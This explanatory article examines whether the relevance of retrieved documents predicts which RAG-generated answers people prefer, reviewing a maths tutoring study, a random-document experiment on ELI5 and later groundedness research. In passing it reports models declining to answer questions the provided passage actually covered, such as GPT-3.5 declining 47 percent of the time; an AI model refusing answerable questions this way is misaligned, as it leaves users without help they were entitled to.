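# Does the relevance of retrieved documents predict which AI answers people prefer?

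## What relevance, grounding and preference mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a large language model. A search component fetches documents that seem related to the question, and the model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. This lets a chatbot draw on a textbook, a company's internal files or the live web, including material the model never saw in training.

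Teams that build RAG systems often test the search component on its own. They measure how well the retrieved documents match the question, work to raise that score, and expect users to like the answers more. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain that search researchers optimised for relevance for decades largely because people can label it easily, whereas usefulness depends on who is asking and why. But users of a RAG system read the answer and may never look at the documents, so a more relevant document helps only if the generator uses it in a way the reader values. This may not happen reliably. In a small study of maths tutoring, *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) found no significant relationship between the relevance of the retrieved text and how people ranked the answers.

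If relevance does not predict preference, a team can spend months improving its search index without producing answers that people like more. A team that tunes its system to users' votes risks producing popular answers that the documents do not support.

### How a RAG system produces an answer

Suppose a pupil types "How do I add fractions?" into a tutoring program that draws on a school textbook. The program answers in three steps.

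1. **Retrieve.** The program compares the question with every section of the book and picks the closest match. Most current systems do this by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how near the lists lie to one another. Here the program picks the section on *multiplying* fractions, an easy mistake, since the two sections share most of their vocabulary.
2. **Insert.** The program pastes that section into the prompt, the text that the generator reads, next to the pupil's question and some instructions.
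3. **Generate.** The generator writes a reply.

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues. They searched 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia and trained the retriever's question encoder together with the generator. Levonian and colleagues note that the term now covers any combination of a language model with document retrieval, and that the common approach is to put the retrieved text in the prompt and train nothing.

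In either version, the generator can also draw on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it learned in training. It can copy the retrieved section, combine it with that knowledge, or ignore it. So a good retrieval doesn't guarantee the pupil a good answer, and the pupil may still get one when the retrieval is bad.

### What each measure records

**Topical relevance** is a property of the retrieved passage: how far it is about the question. Human assessors usually grade it, and language models increasingly do so too. Levonian and colleagues used four grades. "Wrong" means that the passage has nothing to do with the question, "Topic" that it covers the general area without answering, "Partial" that it holds part of an answer, and "Perfect" that it holds a full one. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe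 a scale from 0 to 4 for longer questions with many parts. A passage that deals with one part gets a 2, and a passage that deals with four or more gets a 4. (TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

Researchers then condense the grades into a score for the whole ranked list, most often nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

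DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is the grade of the document at rank i, and a good document adds less to the score the lower it is ranked. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If the section on adding fractions has grade 3 and the section on multiplying has grade 1, ranking the adding section first gives an nDCG of 1, and ranking it second gives about 0.80. The calculation doesn't use the generated answer, so Zhang and colleagues object that nDCG does not directly show whether retrieval improved what the generator wrote.

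**Groundedness** is how far the passage supports what the answer states. A person can judge this by reading both. Levonian and colleagues asked whether the response, or a paraphrase of it, appeared in the document, and offered the grades "None", "Partial" and "Perfect". An LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person, can also split the answer into separate claims and calculate the fraction that the passage supports. A one-sentence answer copied from the passage gets full marks by this measure, even if it doesn't address the question.

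**Citation support** is narrower because it concerns only the page cited for a particular statement. The TREC assessors judge whether each sentence has full, partial or no support from its first cited document, and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer with one partially supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one sentence without a citation. The average score is 0.75 across the two cited sentences but 0.5 across all three, because an uncited sentence counts as unsupported even if it is true and another retrieved passage supports it.

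**Correctness** is whether the answer is true, whatever the passage says. Evaluators usually check it against a reference answer, and the method of checking matters a good deal. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged 1,200 answers and accepted 961. Under exact match, a traditional metric that requires the reference answer and nothing else, only 22 percent of those 961 counted as correct, mostly because the models wrote full sentences. The paper also shows that an answer can be correct without being grounded. Asked where the band One Direction came from, a model named London, which the passage supported, and then added Mullingar, which was also correct but appeared nowhere in the passage.

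**Perceived usefulness** is a person's rating of how helpful a single answer seems, such as a score from 1 to 5. **Preference** is a person's ranking of two or more answers, or their vote for one of them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes for their public website because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same scoring criteria, while almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. The instructions still affect the result. Chatbot Arena lets voters decide for themselves what "better" means, whereas Levonian and colleagues told people to consider whether each response answered the question and was factually correct, so their rankings partly reflect correctness.

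Assessors in the TREC track grade passages, check citations, and count nuggets, which are the separate pieces of information that a complete answer should contain. The track does not measure which answer readers prefer.

### Four answers to the pupil

The tutoring program might reply to the question about adding fractions in any of these ways. The answers and all the scores are invented.

- **A.** "To multiply fractions, multiply the numerators, then multiply the denominators."
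- **B.** "Rewrite both fractions with the same denominator, then add the numerators. So 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6."
- **C.** "First find a common denominator. For 1/2 and 1/3 it is 6, which gives 3/6 and 2/6. Now add the numerators: 5/6."
- **D.** "Great question! Just add the tops and add the bottoms, so 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. You've got this!"

The program retrieved the section on multiplying for A, B and D. For C, it searched again and found the section on adding, which contains the method and the example.

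| | Relevance of passage | Groundedness | Correctness | Usefulness to the pupil (1–5) | Pupil's ranking | Teacher's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Topic | Perfect | True, but answers another question | 1 | 4th | 3rd |
| B | Topic | None | Correct | 4 | 3rd | 2nd |
| C | Perfect | Perfect | Correct | 4 | 2nd | 1st |
| D | Topic | None | Wrong | 5 | 1st | 4th |

Answer A keeps strictly to a poor passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats high groundedness with low helpfulness as a possible sign that the retrieved text lacks the needed information. That diagnosis is right here, and the second search, which led to C, fixes the problem.

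Real systems also give answers like B. When no retrieved document contained the answer to a question, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time. B and C teach the same mathematics. If B were paired with the section on adding, its groundedness would rise from "None" to "Perfect" with no change to its wording. A pupil who sees only the reply cannot notice this difference, so groundedness can probably affect the pupil's vote only through something visible in the reply, such as a citation, a quotation or a mistake that the passage would have prevented.

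D wins with the pupil because the pupil does not yet know how to add fractions. The teacher does, and puts it last.

A program can also say that the passage does not cover the question. Adlakha and colleagues tested this by telling models to reply "I don't know" if the passage lacked the answer. On questions from Google searches, GPT-3.5 declined 98 percent of the time when the passage was irrelevant, but it also declined 47 percent of the time when the passage contained the answer.

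### The trouble with "faithfulness"

Many papers report a "faithfulness" score, but they don't all define it the same way. Adlakha and colleagues call an answer faithful if the passage fully supports it, which is the same as groundedness. Answers A and C are both faithful by that definition.

Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, use a stricter standard, faithfulness. A faithful answer must be supported by the document, answer the question and follow from the conversation, so only C passes. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Spain and gets the reply "Castellano". If the word occurs in the document, the reply is grounded, but it is not faithful because it doesn't answer the question.

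The testing tool DeepEval uses a third, looser definition, which counts an answer as faithful if it makes no claim that contradicts the passage. A section on multiplying contradicts nothing in B or even in D, so it passes with either. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's scale, while a system with no documents scored 0.978 because it had no passage to contradict.

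*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) also records an unrelated use of "faithful", in which a model's written reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process inside the model. Nobody could judge that from the four answers above. A claim that users prefer "unfaithful" answers therefore means little until one knows which definition it uses. Under the second definition, an unfaithful answer may just be one that misses the question, and people's reaction to it would not be surprising.

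### How votes become scores

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. No visitor compares every model with every other, so the site needs a way to build one ranking from many separate contests. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single score, s, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

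P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

With equal scores, the chance is 50 percent. If A is ahead by 1, it wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, about 88 percent. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still ranks models this way and counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. The published figures look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which doesn't change the predictions.

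Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the scores show how often people choose one system over others, but not whether any of them is good. The basic formula also doesn't include the reason for a vote, so a win for accuracy counts the same as a win for a friendly tone.

### What a correlation says

Most of the evidence on relevance and preference comes as correlations. The usual coefficient, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1:

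r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x and y are the two measurements for each answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A positive r means that answers with a higher x tend to have a higher y, and a negative r means the reverse. When r is near zero, a straight line through the data predicts almost nothing. The square of r is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, so an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained.

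The fractions table can serve as an example. If groundedness counts as 0 for "None" and 2 for "Perfect", and the rankings are reversed so that a higher number means a better-liked answer, groundedness correlates at −0.45 with the pupil's preference and at +0.45 with the teacher's. If relevance counts as 1 for "Topic" and 3 for "Perfect", it correlates at 0.26 with the pupil's preference and at 0.77 with the teacher's. Four answers prove nothing, because chance alone could easily produce coefficients of this size. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance would rarely produce one as large. But the groundedness correlation changes sign because a different person ranked the answers, not because there are so few of them.

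A coefficient near zero also needs careful interpretation. If people like moderately grounded answers best and dislike both extremes, r can be close to zero even though groundedness matters a great deal to them. Careless or inconsistent raters also pull r towards zero.

The TREC organisers compared relevance grades from language models with those from human assessors using Kendall's τ, which depends only on whether two measures put things in the same order. Agreement was high across whole systems but much more scattered on individual questions. An automatic score can therefore be good for picking the better of two systems but a poor guide to which of two answers to the same question is better.

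## A maths tutoring study that compared all three measures

Levonian and colleagues collected ratings of relevance, groundedness and preference for the same 51 questions, so their data let us check directly whether the three rise together. They worked with the developers of Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor used mostly by low-income middle-school pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Rori taught procedures in short lessons, and the developers wanted it to answer questions about concepts as well. A language model could do that, but it might state false mathematics convincingly or explain a topic in a way that didn't fit the school's curriculum. The researchers hoped a trusted textbook would help with both problems.

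### The questions, the book and the prompts

Rori had no stored questions of this kind, so the team sampled 554 posts that students had written between 2013 and 2021 on the discussion board of Math Nation, another online maths platform. Many were memes or requests for help with homework. Only 51 were questions about a fact or concept with enough context to answer, such as "what is monomial" and "How do I multiply fractions???????".

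For each question, the program retrieved one section of a free prealgebra textbook published by OpenStax. Some of the questions came from boards for algebra and geometry, which a prealgebra book covers only in part. The team deliberately chose a book that would suit many pupils' questions but not every plausible one.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the answers. It cost less than GPT-4, which made it the more realistic choice for Rori. Every prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor for a 13-year-old in Ghana, to be encouraging and factual, and to prefer short, simple replies. The prompts differed in what they did with the textbook:

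- The no-guidance prompt left the textbook out, so these answers came from parametric knowledge alone.
- The low-guidance prompt included the retrieved section and told the model that "examples and language from the section below may be helpful", but "only if it is relevant".
- The high-guidance prompt included the same section with the instruction "Reference content from this textbook section in your response".

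It is unclear exactly how the strict prompt was worded. The main text gives the sentence above, but the appendix has "Use examples and language from the section below to format your response". Levonian and colleagues show both versions in slides for a December 2023 talk, and the one that begins "Reference content" also includes an instruction to end by relating the question to an example or definition in the textbook. A reader without the book might find such an ending odd, so the wording could have affected the rankings.

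The team settled on each prompt after trying it on one to three sample questions. The model then wrote one answer per question under each of the three prompts, 153 in all. It ran at its default temperature, which leaves some randomness in the wording, so a second run would have produced somewhat different answers.

### Raising groundedness through the prompt

Before asking any people, the team checked whether the prompts changed groundedness. They used three automatic scores that compare an answer with the retrieved section. K-F1++ counts shared words and ignores meaning. BERTScore compares words using numerical representations learned by a language model, so a synonym can count as a near match. BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings, gives one score for the whole text.

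K-F1++ is a variant of an older score called Knowledge F1, which is simple enough to work out by hand:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the section)

Suppose a 60-word answer shares 40 words with a 185-word section. It scores 80/245, or about 0.33. Even if all 60 words came from the section, it would score only 0.49, because the section is so much longer. Copying out the whole section would score 1. This kind of score therefore penalises a tutor for being brief, even though the prompts asked for brevity.

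All three scores rose from no guidance to low guidance and again to high guidance. The team also tried an extreme prompt, labelled "Cheater" in the slides, which told the model to repeat the pupil's question and then copy out the most relevant paragraph in full. Its replies got the highest marks on the two word-by-word scores. The researchers consider these replies poor tutoring because they aren't adapted to the pupil, but they didn't test that judgement in the survey that followed, which left these replies out.

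### Which answers the educators preferred

Nine educators and designers of educational technology judged the answers in a survey. For each question, they saw the three answers in random order and ranked them from best to worst. Further down the page, they saw the textbook section and graded each answer's groundedness from 0 ("None") to 2 ("Perfect"). Three or four people judged the answers to each question, which gave 174 rankings.

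| Prompt | Average rank (1 is best) | Average groundedness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Low guidance | 1.79 | 0.59 |
| No guidance | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| High guidance | 2.16 | 0.90 |

The average ranks follow from the head-to-head results. Low guidance beat high guidance in 63.8 percent of the rankings and beat no guidance in 57.5 percent. No guidance beat high guidance in 51.7 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

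The paper's main finding is that people prefer answers written with retrieval, as long as the prompt is not too strict. The evidence for the effect of strictness is stronger than the evidence for the preference itself. The 57.5 percent share is 100 rankings out of 174. Even if the rankings were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 65 percent, so the true advantage over having no textbook could be close to zero. The rankings were not independent, because several people ranked the same three answers.

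High-guidance answers were clearly the most grounded, but low-guidance answers were not significantly more grounded than answers from a model that had never been given the textbook. This can happen because the model had learned prealgebra in training, and a correct definition of a monomial will resemble the textbook's whether or not the model was given the book. A visibly closer match to the textbook therefore can't be why people preferred the low-guidance answers.

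The team also looked within the low-guidance answers, to see whether raters preferred the more grounded ones. The correlation between rank and groundedness was −0.08 (p = 0.29). Since 1 is the best rank, a negative figure points towards a liking for grounded answers, but groundedness accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in rank. (The 2023 paper calls this rating "perceived faithfulness", although the raters answered the groundedness question.)

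High-guidance answers were far more grounded than no-guidance answers but ranked about the same, so the rankings don't show that people dislike groundedness. Raters preferred the loose prompt's answers to the strict prompt's, possibly for some reason other than the textbook content itself.

An example from the slides by Levonian and colleagues suggests what raters may have noticed. A student who kept forgetting the difference between "commutative" and "associative" asked for a way to remember it. One sample answer is introduced as a simple way to remember but only defines the two words. The other also gives a memory aid: "commutative" starts with the same letter as "change", and "associative" sounds like associating, or grouping. This second answer was probably written with the textbook, since its example, 5 + 3, uses the same numbers as the retrieved section. Those numbers make it slightly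 more grounded, but the student had asked for the memory aid.

In the 2024 conference version of the study, Henkel, Levonian and colleagues give a reason from teaching for expecting this. Reading out the textbook often fails to help, because a pupil's question tends to reveal a gap in earlier knowledge, and a good explanation fills that gap at the pupil's level. They predict that people will prefer "relevance" to groundedness, but by this they mean how well the answer fits the pupil, not the topical relevance of the retrieved section.

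This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because raters didn't score correctness, clarity and fit with the pupil's level separately. The instructions mentioned factual correctness, so some rankings may reflect mistakes the raters spotted.

### Relevance and the rankings

The researchers had another idea about why low guidance won. With low guidance, the model may have used the textbook section only when it was relevant, while the strict prompt forced it to use the section regardless. To test this, three of the authors graded the relevance of all 51 retrieved sections from 0 ("Wrong") to 3 ("Perfect") and averaged their grades.

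The retrieval was mediocre. By the averaged grades, 36 of the 51 sections (70.6 percent) were at least on the right topic, but only 17 (33.3 percent) contained even a partial answer. So for two-thirds of the questions, the strict prompt instructed the model to draw on a section that did not answer the question.

Relevance correlated positively with groundedness (0.56, p < 0.001) and accounted for about 31 percent of its variation. The model probably made somewhat more use of better sections, but the pattern held across all three prompts, including the one without a textbook. If a section contains a full answer to the question, any correct answer will overlap with it, even one the model wrote from memory. Part of the correlation comes from this overlap, so the figure overstates how much the model drew on the book.

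The team found no significant relationship between relevance and preference. As an example, they compared the questions where low guidance beat high guidance with the rest. Average relevance was slightly higher where low guidance won, by 0.19 on the 0–3 scale (p = 0.15), a difference that could easily be chance. The team's explanation, that low guidance won by letting the model ignore bad sections, would predict lower relevance on those questions, and they describe the result as surprising.

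### Three answers from one section

The study's design makes this null result much less informative than it looks. All three answers to a question share the same retrieved section, and therefore the same relevance grade. Raters ranked the three answers first, second and third, so their average rank was always 2, however relevant the section was.

This forces the overall correlation to be zero. Write R for the relevance of one question's section and R̄ for the average relevance across questions. In the formula for Pearson's r, each ranking of that question adds the following to the numerator:

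(R − R̄) × [(1 − 2) + (2 − 2) + (3 − 2)] = (R − R̄) × 0 = 0

Every ranking contributes nothing, so the total is nothing, even if people care a great deal about relevance.

A ranking can hide the effect of relevance, as some invented scores out of 10 show. Suppose that with a relevant textbook section, the low-guidance answer to a question deserves 9, the high-guidance answer 8, and the answer written without the textbook 3. With an irrelevant section, the first two fall to 5 and 4, and the third stays at 3. Relevance adds four points to both answers that used the textbook, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

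Relevance can still change which prompt wins. If a bad section pulled the high-guidance answer down to 2, that answer would drop to last place. The team tested for such shifts and found none that chance couldn't explain, which is some evidence against the idea that raters disliked the strict prompt mainly because of irrelevant sections. But both prompts in that test include the section. Comparing low guidance with no guidance would be a better test of whether relevant text helps. If it does, the low-guidance answer should beat the one without a textbook more often as relevance rises. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers could run that comparison, though 51 questions may be too few to settle it.

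To test whether people prefer answers based on more relevant text, a researcher would have to have them compare answers whose source texts differ in relevance. For example, raters could compare two answers to the same question, written under the same prompt, one from a more relevant section and one from a less relevant section. They could also score each answer's usefulness separately instead of ranking the answers, so that all three answers to a question with a relevant section could score high.

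The design does work well for comparing prompts. The low-guidance and high-guidance answers share the same question, section and model, so differences in relevance can't explain why one beat the other. Changing the instruction raised average groundedness from 0.59 to 0.90, but the better-grounded answer lost 63.8 percent of the time. A team that tightens its prompt to raise groundedness should therefore check whether readers like the new answers less.

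It is harder to tell which part of the instruction made the difference, because the low-guidance prompt both used softer language and allowed the model to ignore the section, while the high-guidance prompt did neither. A prompt such as "use this section if it is relevant, and say so if it isn't" would separate the effect of strict wording from the effect of not being allowed to ignore the section, but the study didn't include one.

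### Automatic scores against human ratings

The educators' ratings also gave the team a way to check the automatic scores. If a program could measure groundedness as people see it, a developer could test thousands of answers without a survey. These are the correlations between each score and the human groundedness ratings:

| Prompt | K-F1++ | BLEURT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
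| Low guidance | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| High guidance | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| All answers | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The highest correlation over all answers is 0.52, for K-F1++, the score that ignores meaning. That leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. None of the three correlations for the no-guidance answers was statistically significant after the team corrected for 12 comparisons.

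The scores also correlated with the relevance of the section, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.42 over all answers. For BERTScore, the correlation was 0.43 among the no-guidance answers alone, which the model had written without seeing any section. That correlation arises because a relevant section and a sensible answer are about the same thing, since the model couldn't have used the textbook. A developer who sees BERTScore rise after improving the search component could therefore wrongly conclude that the generator is using the documents differently.

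### How far to trust the ratings

The people who graded relevance often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat "Topic" and "Partial" as closer together than "Wrong" and "Perfect", was 0.40 for relevance and 0.35 for groundedness. Averaging several raters' grades reduces the noise from this disagreement, but the remaining noise can still hide a real relationship. The ratings do carry some information, since the study still found a relationship between relevance and groundedness.

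The ratings were not fully independent, however. The appendix, which identifies raters by code, shows that two of the three authors who graded relevance also took part in the survey and supplied 45 of its 174 rankings. They also rated groundedness, so their personal views of how well a question, an answer and a section matched could have affected both measures in the 0.56 correlation. The random order of the answers gave some protection against bias, but the authors knew how the prompts worked and may have recognised the style of each.

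No pupils ranked the answers, which Levonian and colleagues call the most important limitation. They had ethical concerns about putting an untested system in front of children. Educators can spot a wrong answer and can guess what a 13-year-old would understand. A 13-year-old may find it harder to spot a wrong answer, and may care about different things, such as whether the reply is short or friendly. The rankings are therefore better evidence of what teachers would approve than of what pupils would choose.

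The results also depend on the model, a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Current models are much stronger at mathematics and need less help from a prealgebra textbook, so the small lead of low guidance over no guidance might shrink or disappear. The effect of a strict prompt is harder to predict, because a newer model might work textbook content into an answer more smoothly, or it might follow the instruction more literally and produce something stiffer. These results don't transfer easily to questions about a company's internal rules or last week's news, which the model can't answer without the document.

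### Later work with pupils

In the 2023 paper, the team said it was preparing a classroom study with safeguards. Most of what it then tested with pupils did not involve retrieval, so the model's answers were not based on a textbook. In December 2023, 109 pupils in six classrooms tried a scripted conversation with GPT-3.5 about growth mindset, the belief that ability improves with practice. More than 8,000 Rori users had the same conversation between February and May 2024. The researchers found none of the model's messages objectionable.

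In *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Cutler, Levonian and Christie (2025) examined what Rori's users wanted during a later scripted chat about the history of mathematics in Africa. Users completed the chat 2,101 times in July and August 2024. The researchers labelled a sample of 806 messages and found 69 in which the user wanted to do something else. Many of these users were openly frustrated. One wrote "Pls can we go straight to the teaching", and another asked for the lowest common multiple of 16. A well-grounded reply about the history would not have pleased either of them. The median age of the 141 users in the sample who gave one was 19, well above the age of 13 given in the earlier prompts.

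A trial also suggests that Rori as a whole helps pupils learn. *Effective and scalable math support* reports on about 1,000 pupils in 11 Ghanaian schools, some of which added two half-hour sessions with Rori each week to their normal lessons. After eight months, scores in those schools had grown more than in the others, with an effect size of 0.37 standard deviations. But those pupils also got extra maths practice, and the trial did not compare Rori with and without retrieved text, so it can't show whether retrieval contributed.

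In the closest follow-up, Xing, Li and Li, two of whom co-wrote the original study, kept the high, low and no guidance conditions but changed the retrieval method. They used a language model to build a knowledge graph (a map of concepts and the links between them) from maths teaching materials, then used the graph to find text for each question. In an experiment with students, they found that low guidance can improve learning gains. This fits the educators' rankings, and learning gains matter more than rankings for a tutor, because teachers may like an answer that doesn't help students learn.

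Their method might also make a loose prompt more valuable. According to *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, a study based on a maths textbook, retrieval through a knowledge graph can bring in excessive or irrelevant content when the task calls for a precise passage. A model that is allowed to ignore some of the retrieved content should be less affected by this. But Xing and colleagues varied the strictness of the prompt, as the 2023 study had done, so their learning result doesn't show how much a more relevant passage would have helped under the same prompt.

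## What happened when relevant documents were replaced with random ones

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested the effect of relevance directly by replacing the documents their system had retrieved with random ones. Readers showed no clear preference between answers generated with the retrieved documents and answers generated with the random ones.

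The system answered questions from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things such as how jellyfish manage without a brain and other users reply in a paragraph or more. For each question, a retriever picked seven Wikipedia paragraphs and a generator wrote an answer from them. The generator had 486 million parameters, very few by current standards. The researchers trained it on about 28,000 old books and then on 272,634 ELI5 questions, each with its retrieved paragraphs and an answer from Reddit. In April 2021, the system led the public leaderboard for ELI5.

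The team swapped the paragraphs only when the system was generating answers, so the generator did not change. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. The system scored 24.42 with the retrieved paragraphs and 24.20 with random ones.

ROUGE-L is weak evidence by itself. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, compared with 16.1 for the original RAG system by Lewis and colleagues. So the team also showed 20 volunteers pairs of answers in random order and asked which one answered the question better. They did this with the generator set to 0.6 and to 0.9. At 0.6, the generator picks each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 60 percent, which keeps the answer closer to the question than at 0.9, where it has more words to choose from.

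| Comparison | Setting | Chose the first | Chose the second | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved paragraphs against random paragraphs | 0.6 | 40% (78) | 33% (64) | 27% (51) |
| Retrieved paragraphs against random paragraphs | 0.9 | 31% (52) | 37% (63) | 32% (54) |
| Retrieved paragraphs against a human-written answer | 0.6 | 14% (29) | 68% (138) | 18% (36) |
| Retrieved paragraphs against a human-written answer | 0.9 | 17% (49) | 72% (203) | 11% (31) |

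People chose answers generated with the retrieved paragraphs slightly more often than those generated with random ones at one setting, and slightly less often at the other. Across both settings, they chose the retrieved paragraphs' answers 130 times and the random paragraphs' answers 127 times. If the choices were independent, the true share for the retrieved paragraphs, excluding ties, is probably between 44 and 57 percent. A small preference could therefore have gone undetected, but a large one is very unlikely.

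The volunteers strongly preferred the human-written answers, so they were not just guessing. In interviews, they said that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually wandered off topic. They found accuracy harder to judge. Most were graduate students in computer science, and the questions covered history, politics and biology. Some also judged which answer was more factually correct. They favoured the answers based on retrieved paragraphs by 10 to 2 at the first setting and those based on random ones by 29 to 23 at the second, but there is too little data to settle the matter.

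### Why the documents made no difference

The generator barely used the documents. Krishna and colleagues counted the nouns, names and numbers in each answer that were not already in the question. When the generator was given the retrieved paragraphs, 34.4 percent of these words also appeared in those paragraphs. The overlap with the retrieved paragraphs was still 31.7 percent when the generator was given random ones instead. Most of the overlap came from the shared topic, as in the tutoring study.

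The retriever was poor. Its first choice matched a page that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer for only about one question in ten, so its "relevant" paragraphs may have been little better than random. But for the roughly 23 percent of questions where at least one retrieved paragraph came from such a page, answers generated with random paragraphs scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L, by 23.91 to 23.74. ROUGE-L scores are weaker evidence than the volunteers' choices.

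Krishna and colleagues suspect that the generator learned during training to ignore its documents. Reddit users had not written their answers from those Wikipedia paragraphs, so the paragraphs seldom helped much in predicting the answers. The generator could also often answer from parametric knowledge, because it had trained on nearly the same questions. Crowd workers compared 300 held-out validation questions with the most similar questions in the training data and found a paraphrase for 81 percent of them.

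This explanation limits what the experiment can tell us about readers. Relevance can affect preference only by changing the answer, and a document that the generator ignores doesn't change it. Suppose that switching to relevant documents visibly improves a share u of the answers, and that readers choose the improved version in a share q of those cases. If they pick at random the rest of the time, the relevant documents win this share of the votes:

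W = 0.5 + u × (q − 0.5)

Suppose readers choose the improved version 90 percent of the time when relevant documents change an answer, and split evenly when the answer stays the same. If only 5 percent of the answers change, answers based on relevant documents get 52 percent of the votes, and a researcher would need nearly 5,000 votes to detect the difference reliably. If 60 percent change, they get 74 percent with the same 90 percent preference, and a few dozen votes are enough.

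The researchers recommend that anyone working on long answers run this control with random documents. It takes few resources, and a team can do it before asking any users to vote. If the answers stay much the same with random documents, a better search index is unlikely to make users happier. The leaderboard would not have revealed the problem, because its combined score went up with good retrieval and good answers whether or not the two were related.

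### How far later models draw on their documents

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, which they revised in October 2025, ran a similar test on larger models. They again used questions from ELI5 and gave the models four kinds of documents:

- documents that people had picked while answering the question themselves
- documents picked by WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and answer from what it finds
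- top results from the search engine Bing
- random documents, which WebGPT had picked for a different question

The team used an automatic classifier to estimate how much of each answer the WebGPT documents supported. Those documents supported 74 percent of GPT-3.5's sentences when it had them, and 34 percent when it had random documents or none. GPT-3.5 seems to have ignored the random documents and written mostly from what it learned in training.

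Chen and colleagues think the earlier result was different because Krishna's generator was trained on documents that rarely helped and on questions that closely resembled the test questions. GPT-3.5 had no such training.

The researchers also kept the documents fixed and changed the model. Three people judged whether the documents supported each sentence in answers to 100 questions. They agreed with each other much more than the raters in the tutoring study did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71.

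| Model | Documents given | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT's | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT's | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | WebGPT's | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Picked by people | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | None | 23% | 6% | 71% |

The first three rows use the same documents, so any relevance score would be identical for all three models. Groundedness still ranges from 61 to 95 percent. WebGPT scores highest, probably because it was the only one of the three trained to write answers from documents. The last two rows show how much support an answer gets by coincidence.

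Some of the unsupported sentences were still useful. One person asked how money travels from someone's pocket through the stock market to a business. The documents explained what shares are, and the model added that people can buy them through a broker or an online platform, which the person asking would probably find helpful. Other unsupported sentences were wrong. In an answer about telling earthquakes from explosions, a model mixed up which produces larger P waves.

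The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024), a study of three datasets and four model families, also found many ungrounded sentences, including some that contained the correct answer. Larger models produced better-grounded answers.

Chen and colleagues did not ask readers which answers they preferred, so their study shows only that the relevance of documents can now affect the answers readers see. For some models, the effect of random documents would be obvious. GPT-4 wrote 480 words on average without documents and 325 with WebGPT's documents, but only 37 with random ones, because it often declined to answer. If Krishna's volunteers had compared GPT-4's answers, they would almost certainly have preferred the ones based on relevant documents.

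But that would be a preference for an answer over a refusal. A team that improves its search component usually replaces a fairly relevant passage with a slightly better one. The resulting answers may differ much less, and an experiment with random documents can't show whether readers would notice the difference.

### What the model already knows

A model can answer from the retrieved documents or from what it learned in training, and the prompt strongly affects which it uses. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt to answer only from the passages provided and otherwise reply "Not enough information". When the passages were true but off-topic, the model gave that reply in all 147 runs. When it had no passages and could use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7 percent of the same questions correctly. The experiment had only 37 distinct questions,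 but it shows that under a strict prompt, whether a reader gets an answer at all can depend on the relevance of the passages.

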